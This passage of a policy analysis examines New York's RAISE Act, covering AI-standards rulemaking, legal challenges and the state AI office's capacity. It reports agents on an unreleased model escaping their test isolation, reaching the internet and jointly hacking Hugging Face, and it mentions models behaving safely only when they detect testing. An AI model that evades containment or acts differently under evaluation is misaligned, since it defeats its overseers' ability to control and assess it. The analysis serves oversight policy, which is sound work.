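The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in October 2022, also unanimously. Judge Singas (2022), in *Matter of Independent Ins. Agents & Brokers of N.Y., Inc.*, readily rejected the delegation argument. The legislature had expressly let DFS set professional standards for people who sell insurance and had told it to encourage honesty and fair practices. DFS had more than a decade of experience with the earlier version of the rule, and there was no failed bill on the subject. Most of this is not true of DIGIT and AI today. But the minimum-standards bill would give DIGIT an express power to set standards, and by the deadline it would have some experience with the RAISE Act.

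DFS has also defended a more controversial rule, issued in 2017, that required health insurance policies to cover medically necessary abortions. The rule exempted religious employers, but several church groups considered the exemption too narrow. A state appeals court held in 2020 that the *Boreali* considerations favored DFS (Freeman, 2020). The Court of Appeals upheld the rule in 2024, two years after the legislature had put the same requirement into a statute (Insurance Journal, 2024).

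The US Supreme Court then ordered New York's courts to reconsider the church groups' case in light of a new religious liberty ruling, and in January 2026 the state agreed to stop trying to enforce the requirement against the groups, according to Catholic News Agency (2026). DFS had the power to make the rule, but the rule could still be challenged under the US Constitution.

### Is "unreasonable" too vague?

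A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no clear standard for enforcing it. Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law. In the insurance case, nobody had yet enforced the rule against the groups that sued, so they had to show that it was vague in every possible application, not just in some borderline cases.

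Singas found the rule clear because DFS had spelled out what acting in a customer's best interest involved. An agent had to collect relevant information about the customer, act with the care of a prudent person in the same job, recommend a suitable product and document the reasons. The earlier version of the rule had required products to be "suitable" without defining the word, and DFS added the detail after it found that the industry disagreed about the meaning.

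Section 1430 would use "unreasonable" only in its instructions to DIGIT, so nobody could break the law by misunderstanding it. Vagueness would become a serious question if DIGIT copied the word into its regulation without defining it further. New York courts often accept reasonableness as a standard. Singas cited a ban on noise that would disturb "a reasonable person of normal sensibilities", which the court had upheld. Most people know roughly how much noise is normal on their street, but nobody has comparable experience with catastrophic risk from AI.

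Even a bare ban on unreasonable risk might survive a challenge brought before enforcement, since a developer that did no testing at all would clearly violate it. The ban would be much weaker in a lawsuit against a developer that had made a serious effort and reached a debatable conclusion. DIGIT would face less legal risk if it listed the steps a framework must include, as DFS did for insurance. It could keep some general language for situations it had not foreseen.

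### How a developer would challenge a rule

A company would usually challenge an agency's rule through an Article 78 proceeding, a relatively quick kind of lawsuit against a government body under New York's civil procedure law. The company normally has four months to file in a trial court, which New York calls the Supreme Court. It can argue that the agency exceeded its power, failed to follow the required procedure, misread the law or acted arbitrarily. If the company wins, the judge can annul the rule. A company that wants to challenge the statute itself asks for a declaratory judgment, and often combines that request with an Article 78 proceeding.

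An Article 78 proceeding can also force an agency to do what the law requires. If DIGIT missed the deadline in the minimum-standards bill, someone could ask a court to order it to act. That person would first have to show an injury different from the general public's, which could be hard when the danger is a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

How much a judge defers to the agency depends on the issue. New York courts defer a great deal on whether a rule is sensible. In the insurance case, Singas wrote that a challenger must show that a rule is "so lacking in reason" that it is "essentially arbitrary", and that judges should not second-guess the policy behind it. The court accepted DFS's prediction that compliance costs would be minimal, although the leading trade group had estimated $5 million to $10 million.

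Courts defer less to agencies on what a statute means. Since *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), New York courts have generally deferred to an agency's reading if it draws on technical knowledge or the agency's understanding of how an industry operates. If the question is only what the legislature's words mean, judges decide it for themselves. A judge would therefore probably defer to DIGIT on whether a biological weapons test needs outside experts, but would decide independently whether a power to set standards for frameworks lets DIGIT forbid the release of a model.

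Litigation could take years. The insurance groups sued in November 2018 and lost for good in October 2022. If DIGIT adopted its standards in July 2028 and a challenge took as long, the final ruling would come in mid-2032. The standards might or might not be in force before then. The smoking code stayed suspended throughout its litigation, while the insurance rule took effect before its case ended.

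### Why recent federal rulings don't settle the matter

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to a federal agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required an agency claiming power of unusual economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a claim that Congress had given away too much of its own power, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow.

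None of these rulings determines how much power New York's legislature can give DFS. *Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover state agencies. *West Virginia* concerns how to read acts of Congress, and *Consumers' Research* concerns the clause of the US Constitution that gives Congress its powers. States can divide power among their own branches differently. In *Highland Farms Dairy v. Agnew* (1937), the Supreme Court rejected a federal constitutional objection to Virginia's delegation of power to a milk commission. New York's judges could still adopt the reasoning of the first three rulings if they found it persuasive.

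Under these rulings, a federal agency that tried to block dangerous AI models under a general consumer protection law would probably lose in court, because Congress would not have clearly given it that power. The agency would be much more likely to win if Congress passed a law that expressly let it prevent "unreasonable" risk, because under *Loper Bright*, Congress can use words like "reasonable" to leave an agency some discretion.

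### Challenges to a statute and a rule alike

New York could avoid the *Boreali* problem by putting the standards in the statute. Federal law could still override them, just as it could override state regulations.

Congress could preempt, or displace, state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. A September Senate draft would have let Washington block unsafe models while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The proposals have since moved in New York's favor. By early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. None of them has become law.

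President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge state laws that conflict with it. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the task force's creation displaces no state law, because the government still has to win in court. Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York's Rewrite* explains that the order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. If the commission claimed its standard overrode the RAISE Act, *Loper Bright* could help New York, since a judge would decide whether Congress had given the commission that power without deferring to the commission's view.

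As of early December 2026, neither the task force nor any developer appears to have sued over the RAISE Act. A challenge may be more likely once the Act takes effect in January. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California laws could be "prime targets". In September a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national AI policy.

In April 2026, the AI company xAI challenged a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later, making it the federal government's first case of this kind. Baker Botts reported that xAI accused Colorado of forcing it to change its model's outputs to fit the state's views, and of regulating development that happened entirely outside the state. The court did not rule on these arguments. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law while xAI prepared its request for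 an injunction, and then replaced the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had attacked the law as forcing "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies, a criticism that would be hard to make of a requirement to test for biological weapons.

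The First Amendment may be a more serious problem for New York, because the RAISE Act works largely by making companies publish information. In November 2026 the technology trade group NetChoice sued over a state law requiring mental health warnings on social media (Mion 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law*). Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports NetChoice's argument that the law compels companies "to speak the state's preferred message", and notes that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

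The RAISE Act currently lets developers describe their practices in their own words, which should make it easier to defend than a law requiring a warning written by the state. Governments generally have more freedom to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. But a developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are neither factual nor uncontroversial. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X on a somewhat similar point, finding that California probably could not make the company report how it defined categories such as hate speech.

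Minimum standards would make developers publish commitments the state had chosen, which sounds more like compelled speech. But the standards could also help New York's case, because their main purpose would be to make developers test and secure their models, and a state can regulate conduct even if the company also has to write it down. The case would be stronger if the standards governed what developers do and did not require them to endorse any opinion about how dangerous AI is.

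Courts also read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. The RAISE Act applies only to models with a link to New York, but a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for one state, so a New York safety standard would affect its products everywhere. Courts probably would not strike down the standard for that reason alone. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A developer would have a better argument if two states imposed standards it could not meet at the same time.

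## How is a rule made, and could it keep up with AI?

New York agencies make most of their rules under the State Administrative Procedure Act (SAPA), and the minimum-standards bill would require DIGIT to do the same. Before a rule takes effect, the agency normally has to publish it, justify it and answer objections. DIGIT would have to do this for its first standards and for almost every later change.

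### The steps and their time limits

Most of the time limits are in section 202 of SAPA, which the New York State Senate's *Rule making procedure* (2020) gives in full. DIGIT's rule would go through these steps:

1. **Consulting and drafting.** SAPA sets no time limit here and does not generally require an agency to show anyone an early draft. DFS sometimes does so anyway. In 2026 it posted drafts of two other rules and took comments on each for ten days before formally proposing them. DFS also has to submit a regulatory agenda for publication, under Public.Law's *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 202-D*, but it can adopt a rule that was not on the agenda.
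2. **Writing the impact statements.** The agency must estimate what the rule will cost companies and the state, summarize each study it relied on, discuss any significant alternatives it considered, and explain why the rule goes beyond any federal minimum. These requirements come from the New York State Senate's *Regulatory impact*. The agency must also evaluate the effect on jobs, according to the New York State Senate's *Job impact*.
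3. **Proposing the rule.** The agency publishes a notice in the State Register, a weekly bulletin, and accepts comments for at least 60 days. If the rule is longer than 2,000 words, the Register carries a summary and the agency posts the full text online. A public hearing is necessary only if another statute requires one, and the minimum-standards bill does not.
4. **Answering the comments.** The agency publishes an assessment that summarizes the issues people raised, gives its reasons for rejecting significant alternatives, and describes any changes it made. If commenters' cost estimates differed significantly from its own, it must address those too.
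5. **Revising the rule.** If the agency makes a substantial revision, it has to publish the new text and take comments for at least another 45 days.
6. **Adopting the rule.** The agency files the final text with the secretary of state and publishes a notice of adoption. The rule takes effect on publication unless a statute or the rule itself sets a later date, as Public.Law's *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 203* explains.

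DIGIT could finish a rule in a little over two months from publication if it changed nothing important. One substantial revision would raise the minimum to 105 days, plus the time needed to read the comments and rewrite the rule. A proposal expires if the agency has not adopted it within 365 days of publishing it, or of the last public hearing if there was one. If the agency submits a revised version in the final 90 days, it gets 90 more, so with a single extension DIGIT would have at most 455 days before it had to start again.

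Some of the paperwork would be easier for DIGIT than for most agencies. The New York State Senate's *Regulatory flexibility for small businesses* (2020) requires an agency to write a separate analysis of any rule that burdens small businesses and to actively seek their views. DIGIT could probably skip both steps, because its standards would bind only companies with revenues above $500 million. The cost estimate would be harder, because developers have most of the information about what testing and security cost.

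SAPA also requires an agency to consider using performance standards instead of design standards, which prescribe a method. DIGIT could consider and reject a performance standard for catastrophic risk as a whole, because nobody can yet measure whether a developer meets one.

An agency normally has to review a rule by the fifth calendar year after adopting it and every five years after that, according to the New York State Senate's *Review of existing rules* (2020). The first review comes by the third year if the rule needed certain impact statements, unless the agency justifies a different date. Under these defaults, DIGIT could wait until 2033 to review a rule adopted in 2028. The minimum-standards bill would require a review every year, which is one of its more useful provisions. If a review found a problem, DIGIT would still have to draft an amendment and go through the rulemaking steps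 again.

### DFS's rule on buy now, pay later loans

DFS's recent work on "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers pay in installments, is a better guide to how long a rule takes in practice than the limits in SAPA. New York passed a statute on these loans in 2025 but left most of the detail to DFS. Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Teases Extensive New BNPL Requirements in Pre-Proposal Rulemaking Activity* (2026) points out that the statute does not take effect by itself, so lenders have no new duties until DFS finishes its rule.

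| Date | Step | Months since the statute |
|---|---|---|
| May 9, 2025 | Governor signs the statute | 0 |
| July 2025 | DFS requests information from the public | 2 |
| February 23, 2026 | DFS posts a draft, with comments due by March 5 | 9½ |
| July 15, 2026 | DFS formally proposes the rule | 14 |
| September 14, 2026 | Comment period ends | 16 |
| December 4, 2026 | DFS has still not adopted the rule | 19 |

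McDermott's *New York proposes expansive regulation of buy now, pay later products* gives the signing date, and PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations* gives the comment dates for the draft. Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* gives the dates of the request for information and the formal proposal. In early December, *Holiday shoppers put $1.1 billion on installment plans* (2026) reported that DFS still listed the rule among its proposals.

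About three quarters of those 19 months passed before DFS formally proposed anything. The comment period that SAPA requires took two months. Most of the delay therefore came from deciding what the rule should contain, and a shorter comment period would not have saved much time.

DFS had a lot to decide, since the rule covers licensing, capital, interest, late fees, disclosures, underwriting, refunds, disputes and data privacy. Between the early draft and the formal proposal, DFS excluded mortgages for buying a home, dropped a ban on asking customers for tips, and added a requirement that lenders give customers a reasonably accessible way to pay. The early draft seems to have been worth publishing, although it put nearly five months between the two texts.

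The protections will start 180 days after DFS adopts the rule. Even if DFS adopted it this month, they would not start until June 2027, more than two years after the statute. The proposal will expire if DFS has not adopted or revised it by July 15, 2027.

DFS has moved faster when it already had most of the text. On June 9, 2026, it posted a draft rule on stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value fixed, usually at one dollar. Six weeks later, on July 22, it formally proposed the same text, according to Orrick's *NYDFS files formal proposal to align stablecoin oversight with GENIUS Act* (2026). DFS had been applying many of the requirements through guidance since June 2022, and it was adding others to match a new federal law.

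DIGIT would have to write its first AI standards without several years of its own guidance to build on. Copying parts of the European Code might save months, but DIGIT would still have to decide what "unreasonable" risk means, which the Code does not define.

### Could DIGIT meet the July 2028 deadline?

The minimum-standards bill would give DIGIT until July 1, 2028 to adopt its regulations. The table below applies the pace of the installment loan rule to four dates for the governor's signature. The first date has already passed and is included for comparison. December 19 is the day Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in 2025. The adoption dates are the earliest possible at this pace, because DFS has not yet finished the installment loan rule.

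| Bill signed | Time until the deadline | Formal proposal | Earliest adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | 24 months | September 2027 | January 2028 | Could have met it |
| March 31, 2027 | 15 months | June 2028 | October 2028 | Misses by almost 4 months |
| June 30, 2027 | 12 months | September 2028 | January 2029 | Misses by almost 7 months |
| December 19, 2027 | 6 months | February 2029 | July 2029 | Misses by more than a year |

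At this pace of 19 months, DIGIT would meet the deadline only if the bill became law by early December 2026. The next legislative session starts in January, so the bill could not realistically become law in time.

DIGIT could work faster than DFS did on installment loans. Suppose Hochul signed a bill on December 19, 2027, and DIGIT wanted time for one substantial revision. It would have to publish the revised text by mid-May 2028. Even if it took only three weeks to read the first round of comments and rewrite the rule, it would have to publish the original proposal in late February. That would leave about ten weeks to consult the six groups named in the bill, draft the standards and write the impact statements. DIGIT might manage this if it mostly copied an existing standard, but it probably couldn't do much original work.

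DIGIT could also start early, since nothing stops it from requesting information or studying developers' frameworks in 2027, before the legislature acts. The main constraint might be staff. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September 2026. However, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that DFS employees with experience in technology regulation were already working on the Act and that more full-time staff would join in the coming months.

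The bill sets a deadline for DIGIT to adopt the regulations but not for developers to comply with them. If DIGIT adopted them on the last permitted day and gave developers 180 days, as DFS plans to give lenders, developers would first have to comply in late December 2028.

Federal agencies often miss deadlines set by Congress, so it would not be unusual for DIGIT to be late. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to write hundreds of rules, many by fixed dates. The law firm Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2012) found that 221 deadlines had passed by July 2012 and that agencies had missed 140 of them, or 63%. *Statutory Deadlines in Environmental Legislation* (1985), a study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute, found that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of its deadlines.

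Those agencies had far more rules to write than DIGIT would, so the percentages probably overstate its chance of being late. Even a missed deadline can be useful if it makes the agency start sooner. But a statutory deadline doesn't guarantee that standards will exist by then, so legislators may want a fallback standard that applies if DIGIT is late.

### What studies of rulemaking have found

Many scholars of administrative law would doubt that agencies can update rules faster than legislatures can amend statutes, which is a common argument for having an agency set AI standards. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that federal rulemaking had "ossified", or become slow and rigid. Congress and presidents kept requiring more analyses, and courts examined agencies' reasoning so closely that an agency had to build an enormous record to defend a rule.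 After going through this once, an agency would be reluctant to reopen even an outdated rule, and it might use other tools instead of rulemaking. McGarity's evidence came mostly from the experience of particular agencies, such as the federal auto safety regulator, which had largely turned from writing new standards to ordering recalls.

Two political scientists, Jason and Susan Yackee, tested the idea on larger sets of rules. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) studied federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found little sign that extra procedural requirements slowed agencies much. Some requirements were even associated with faster completion. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) looked at the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, when many of the procedures McGarity complained about first appeared, and found the evidence of serious ossification mixed and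 fairly weak.

Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that most of the Interior Department's rules were too routine to test the theory, which is about important rules that powerful groups will fight. A large sample of ordinary rules can hide a serious problem with the important ones. A study of proposed or finished rules also cannot count those that agencies never attempted because the process looked too hard.

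The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked at smaller sets of more important rules. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 rules from four agencies took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that 58 significant standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

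An agency with the power to update its standards may still fail to keep them current. OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals are a particularly bad case. The agency adopted most of them in 1971, from lists that were already a few years old. In 1989 it tried to update them with a single rule covering 428 substances. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown separately for each substance that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible. Most of the 1971 limits are still in force.

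In New York, DIGIT's standards would be more like the rules the GAO studied than those the Yackees studied, because they would be technical and a few rich companies would have strong reasons to fight them. But the state's courts seem to demand less of an agency than the court in the OSHA case did, judging by how readily the Court of Appeals accepted DFS's cost prediction for its insurance rule.

Evidence from the states also gives some reason to think that procedure isn't the main obstacle. *Speed Bumps and Roadblocks* (Shapiro 2002) compared changes to child care regulations in eight states whose agencies faced different procedural requirements, and found that politics mattered more than procedure. I would read the federal evidence similarly, except for the most contested rules.

 

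### The legislature's own record

State Senator Gounardes and his colleagues introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The bill that rewrote it appeared on January 6, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and became law on March 27. New York therefore took 12 months to settle the text of an entirely new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, 21 months after it was introduced. DFS has already spent 19 months on its installment loan rule, which only adds detail to an existing statute.

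The rewrite is even harder to reconcile with the claim that agencies are faster. It replaced the whole Act in 80 days, less than the 105 days that SAPA requires for a rule with one substantial revision. This comparison somewhat understates the time the legislature needed, because the governor and legislators had agreed on the changes before the 80 days began. But an agency also does most of its work before it publishes a proposal.

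Delegating to an agency would probably delay the first set of standards. Standards written into a bill could bind developers as soon as it took effect, but an agency would have to wait for the bill to pass before it could start making rules.

The case for an agency is stronger when it comes to updates. The RAISE Act passed, but most bills don't. The smoking bills failed, and the minimum-standards bill stalled. Legislators also do nearly all their work between January and June. An amendment that everyone wants can pass in weeks, but a contested one may wait for years, and nobody has to take it up. DIGIT could propose a change at any time of year without getting two chambers to agree, and under the bill it would have to consider one every year.

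The RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 computing operations shows how a number in a statute can become outdated. President Biden used the same figure in an executive order in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. The figure will be more than three years old when the Act takes effect. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold could eventually be as dangerous as the ones legislators had in mind.

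The minimum-standards bill would not fix this. It would let DIGIT change what a framework must contain, but the definition of a frontier model would stay in the statute. DIGIT could recommend a new threshold in its annual report, but only the legislature could adopt it.

Neither body can keep pace with new models. In 2026 the leading developers released frontier models every few months. A company that released one every four months would have released almost five in the 19 months DFS has spent on installment loans so far, and almost four in the about 15 months DFS took to make its last major amendment to its cybersecurity rule. Even a rule that went through SAPA in the minimum time, with one revision, would take nearly as long as the four months between models.

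How much this matters depends on what the standard requires. A named test could lose its value within a year if developers trained their models to pass it. A rule that gave outside experts a set number of hours with each new model should last longer, because the experts can change their methods without waiting for DIGIT.

### Faster ways to update

**Guidance.** DIGIT could publish its view of good practice without notice and comment, as long as the document created no new legal duties. DFS does this regularly. It issued stablecoin guidance in June 2022 that will stay in effect until the new regulation applies, more than four years later, according to Markets Media's *NYDFS Proposes Stablecoin Regulation* (2026).

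Guidance from DIGIT would carry less force than guidance from DFS. A stablecoin issuer needs DFS's approval to do business under its supervision, so it has a strong reason to follow advice that is not formally binding. AI developers have to register with DIGIT but do not need its permission to release a model, and the attorney general could not penalize a developer just for not following the guidance. Guidance might still influence a judge who had to decide whether a framework described something "in detail". The public also loses its right to comment when DIGIT issues guidance instead of a rule, though DIGIT could still ask for comments.

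**Emergency rules.** An agency can skip some or all of the usual notice and comment steps if it finds that it must act immediately to protect public health, safety or general welfare. The rule has full legal force but lasts only 90 days. The agency can then readopt it for 60 days at a time. Before the first readoption, the agency must have submitted an ordinary proposal. For a second or later readoption, it must also publish its assessment of the comments. SAPA does not limit the number of readoptions.

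Suppose someone discovers that several frontier models behave safely only when they can tell they are being tested. DIGIT could issue an emergency rule requiring a new kind of test, and use the same notice to propose a permanent version. The 60-day comment period would run while the emergency rule was in force, leaving 30 days to answer the comments and adopt the permanent rule before the emergency rule lapsed. If the comments led to a substantial revision, readopting the emergency rule once would keep the requirement in force until day 150.

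This would probably be DIGIT's best tool for a sudden danger. It would not work for ordinary updates, because the agency has to describe the specific need and explain why the public should get less time than usual. A developer could challenge that explanation in court. If new models come out every few months, it is hard to argue that the next one is an emergency merely because it is new.

If an agency thinks nobody is likely to object to a rule, it can propose it as a consensus rule and leave out most of the impact statements. DFS used this route to move a filing date in its cybersecurity rule from February to April, according to a notice quoted by CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry. A single objection forces the agency to withdraw the proposal and start again through the ordinary process. DIGIT could correct a date or a cross-reference this way, but one developer's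 objection could stop anything more ambitious.

**Outside standards.** DIGIT could save a good deal of drafting by requiring frameworks to follow another body's document, such as a standard from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. However, a New York agency that incorporates an outside document normally has to identify a particular edition, so DIGIT would need to amend its rule to adopt the next one. If it tried to require whatever edition was current, the outside body could change developers' duties without a New York comment period. A developer could also argue that DIGIT had handed over a power that the legislature gave only to DIGIT.

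The European Code's phrase "state of the art" avoids part of this problem because the standard it sets changes as the field advances. But developers and the attorney general may disagree about what the state of the art is, and nobody will know who is right until a court decides.

The 60-day and 45-day minimum comment periods apply only where no other statute sets a different time, so legislators could allow 30 days for DIGIT's annual updates when they reintroduce the minimum-standards bill. Large developers would have little trouble responding in that time, since they will have lawyers watching for each proposal, but university researchers and small nonprofits might find it harder.

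A shorter comment period would also save little time. If DFS had taken comments on its installment loan rule for only 30 days, it would have saved one month out of 19. Legislators could probably save more by giving DIGIT a deadline of, say, 90 days after each annual review to propose an amendment or publish its reasons for leaving the standards unchanged.

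## Does a financial regulator have the technical capacity?

A faster procedure helps only if DIGIT can tell which changes to make. To set minimum safety standards, it would have to decide which tests of an AI model to require and recognize when a company has done them badly. Although DFS is a financial regulator, it has some relevant expertise, particularly in cybersecurity and confidential reporting. It has much less experience with how AI models behave, and understanding that behavior is the hardest part of the job.

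### Why the office is in DFS

New York's leaders have said little about why they chose a financial regulator. According to *What rules has New York placed on AI?*, state officials said the choice built on DFS's experience with complex, high-risk industries. Kaitlin Asrow, then acting superintendent, said DFS had already helped shape the responsible use of AI in finance and was ready to expand that work. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors described the new office's duties and funding but gave no reason for putting it in DFS.

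The officials are in effect arguing that DFS is good at regulating. That skill is useful, but checking whether an insurer uses an algorithm fairly is very different from checking whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

The obvious alternatives to DFS also had drawbacks. Under the version of the Act that passed in June 2025, developers would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. California's developers report to an emergency services office. Emergency managers know how to respond to a disaster, but unlike DFS, they don't routinely write detailed rules for large companies or bill them for the cost of supervision.

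DFS is also large. According to Insurance Journal, it had 1,390 staff and a budget of about $361 million in September 2025, and regulated more than 3,000 institutions. Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025) reports that since 2022 DFS has hired its first chief technology officer and first chief risk officer. Both hires were part of an effort to modernize the department's own systems, so they are weak evidence that DFS can evaluate someone else's AI model.

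### What carries over from supervising banks

| What DIGIT would have to judge | Closest skill in financial supervision | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Cybersecurity supervision | Most of it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Checking banks' statistical models | Some of the method, little of the subject |
| Safeguards against misuse | Checking how banks detect money laundering | Some |
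| Risk of losing control of a model | Controls on employees who hide their actions | Very little |
| Risks from a developer's internal use | Confidential reporting | Handling the reports, but not interpreting them |

The experience of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) is most relevant to weight security. DFS has had a cybersecurity regulation since 2017 and says it has investigated hundreds of incidents. An examiner who can check who has access to a bank's payment system can ask much the same questions about who can copy a model's weights. But a developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels stolen card numbers, so DIGIT would probably want stricter standards than DFS applies to most banks, especially for protection against foreign governments.

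Dangerous-capability tests are harder for a financial regulator to assess. Banks use statistical models to price loans and predict losses, and their supervisors have long experience of checking these models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator told banks to have each model's assumptions challenged by competent people who had not built it, and to compare its predictions with what actually happened. Suppose a bank predicts that its trading losses will exceed a certain amount on 1% of days. It should see two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. If it sees 12, the supervisor has good reason to think the model is wrong. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check test results against, so DIGIT would have to judge the quality of the tests directly.

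For example, suppose a developer gives 20 novices its model and 20 others only a search engine, and asks everyone to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Three people with the model succeed, compared with one without it. The developer truthfully reports that the difference is not statistically significant. A good bank examiner would notice that the groups are much too small to rule out a large effect, but probably wouldn't notice that the task left out the step that defeats most real attempts, or that the testers used a version of the model that refuses many questions about viruses. DIGIT would need a virologist and someone experienced in testing models to catch those problems.

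Safeguards are a little closer to what DFS knows. Banks run software that flags suspicious payments, and a supervisor can check how a bank chose the threshold for an alert and whether anyone investigates the alerts. A supervisor could ask similar questions about a developer's software for spotting dangerous requests. But DIGIT would also need to know how people get around an AI model's safeguards, and they keep inventing new ways to do it.

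Experience in financial supervision helps least with the risk of losing control of an AI model. Banks do have to guard against employees who hide what they are doing, which is one reason a bank has one team make trades and another confirm them. A developer can apply the same idea by monitoring a model with a system that the model can't alter. A bank examiner could check that the monitoring system is separate from the model, but would have no training in judging whether the model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

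A developer's internal use of an unreleased model can be dangerous. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with some safeguards off. Most of the agents were running on an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

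DFS should be good at keeping developers' quarterly summaries of these risks secret, because bank supervisors handle confidential information every day. But judging whether a test's isolation would hold takes a security engineer who understands AI agents.

### No power to examine

Bank examiners can visit a bank, read its internal records and interview its staff, so they don't rely only on what the bank sends them. This may be the most valuable skill in DFS, but DIGIT has no clear power to use it on AI developers.

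The New York State Senate's text of the amended Act contains no right to inspect a developer or test its models. Each large developer must give DIGIT three contacts to receive its inquiries, but the Act does not expressly require them to answer. DIGIT could ask for more reports under section 1429, but it would still depend on the developer to describe its own practices accurately. The minimum-standards bill would not add a power to inspect.

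DIGIT may get some information from the attorney general. Her new AI unit will investigate potential harms and enforce state laws, according to StateScoop. In September her office publicized a portal for technology workers who want to report dangerous AI development, Spangler reported. A whistleblower might reveal that a company's tests were much weaker than its framework implied. But an examiner can check every company each year, while whistleblowers come forward unpredictably.

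The case for keeping DIGIT in DFS would be considerably stronger if legislators gave DIGIT the power to examine developers. It would have to add technical specialists to the examination teams, but it could use the department's existing training for examiners and procedures for protecting what they find.

### DIGIT's staff and budget

DIGIT's only publicly announced full-time hire appears to be its deputy director, Marc Gilman. Spangler reported that he is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham's law school and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Most of DIGIT's work in its first months will be registering developers, setting up reporting channels and explaining the Act. Gilman's background is good preparation for that work but less relevant to judging a test for biological weapons.

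By early December 2026, the state did not seem to have announced a director, any technical hires, a total headcount or a separate budget for DIGIT. The office may have more capacity than this suggests, since other DFS employees also work on the Act. But there is no public evidence yet that anyone at DIGIT has tested a frontier model.

Money should not be the main obstacle, because under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the Department of Financial Services (DFS) charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. A large developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

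The Act does not define the shares, so DFS might divide the costs equally or in proportion to revenue. If shares followed revenue, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay 100 times as much as one with $500 million.

Even a much bigger office would cost these companies little. DFS's budget is about $260,000 per employee. At that rate, an office of 20 people would cost $5.2 million a year. If eight developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $650,000, or 0.13% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. If the cost tripled to attract specialists, each share would still be below 0.4% of that threshold.

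DFS still needs the legislature's approval to spend this money. The charge also covers only the RAISE Act, so DIGIT would need other funding for its wider work on digital technology laws. If DIGIT depends on the industry for its budget, the industry could gain some influence over it.

Hiring will probably be harder than funding. A developer can pay an experienced safety researcher several times a typical state salary and offer access to models that a state employee may never see. DIGIT could look for people who care more about public service, or borrow researchers from universities for a year or two. It would need to start recruiting well before it drafted any standards.

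### The research center at Binghamton

New York is also building technical expertise outside DIGIT. On November 10, 2026, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. The center will bring together more than 80 scientists from around the state to test advanced AI models and study how to make them safer, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Hochul argued that the state should not have to rely on AI companies' claims about their own models.

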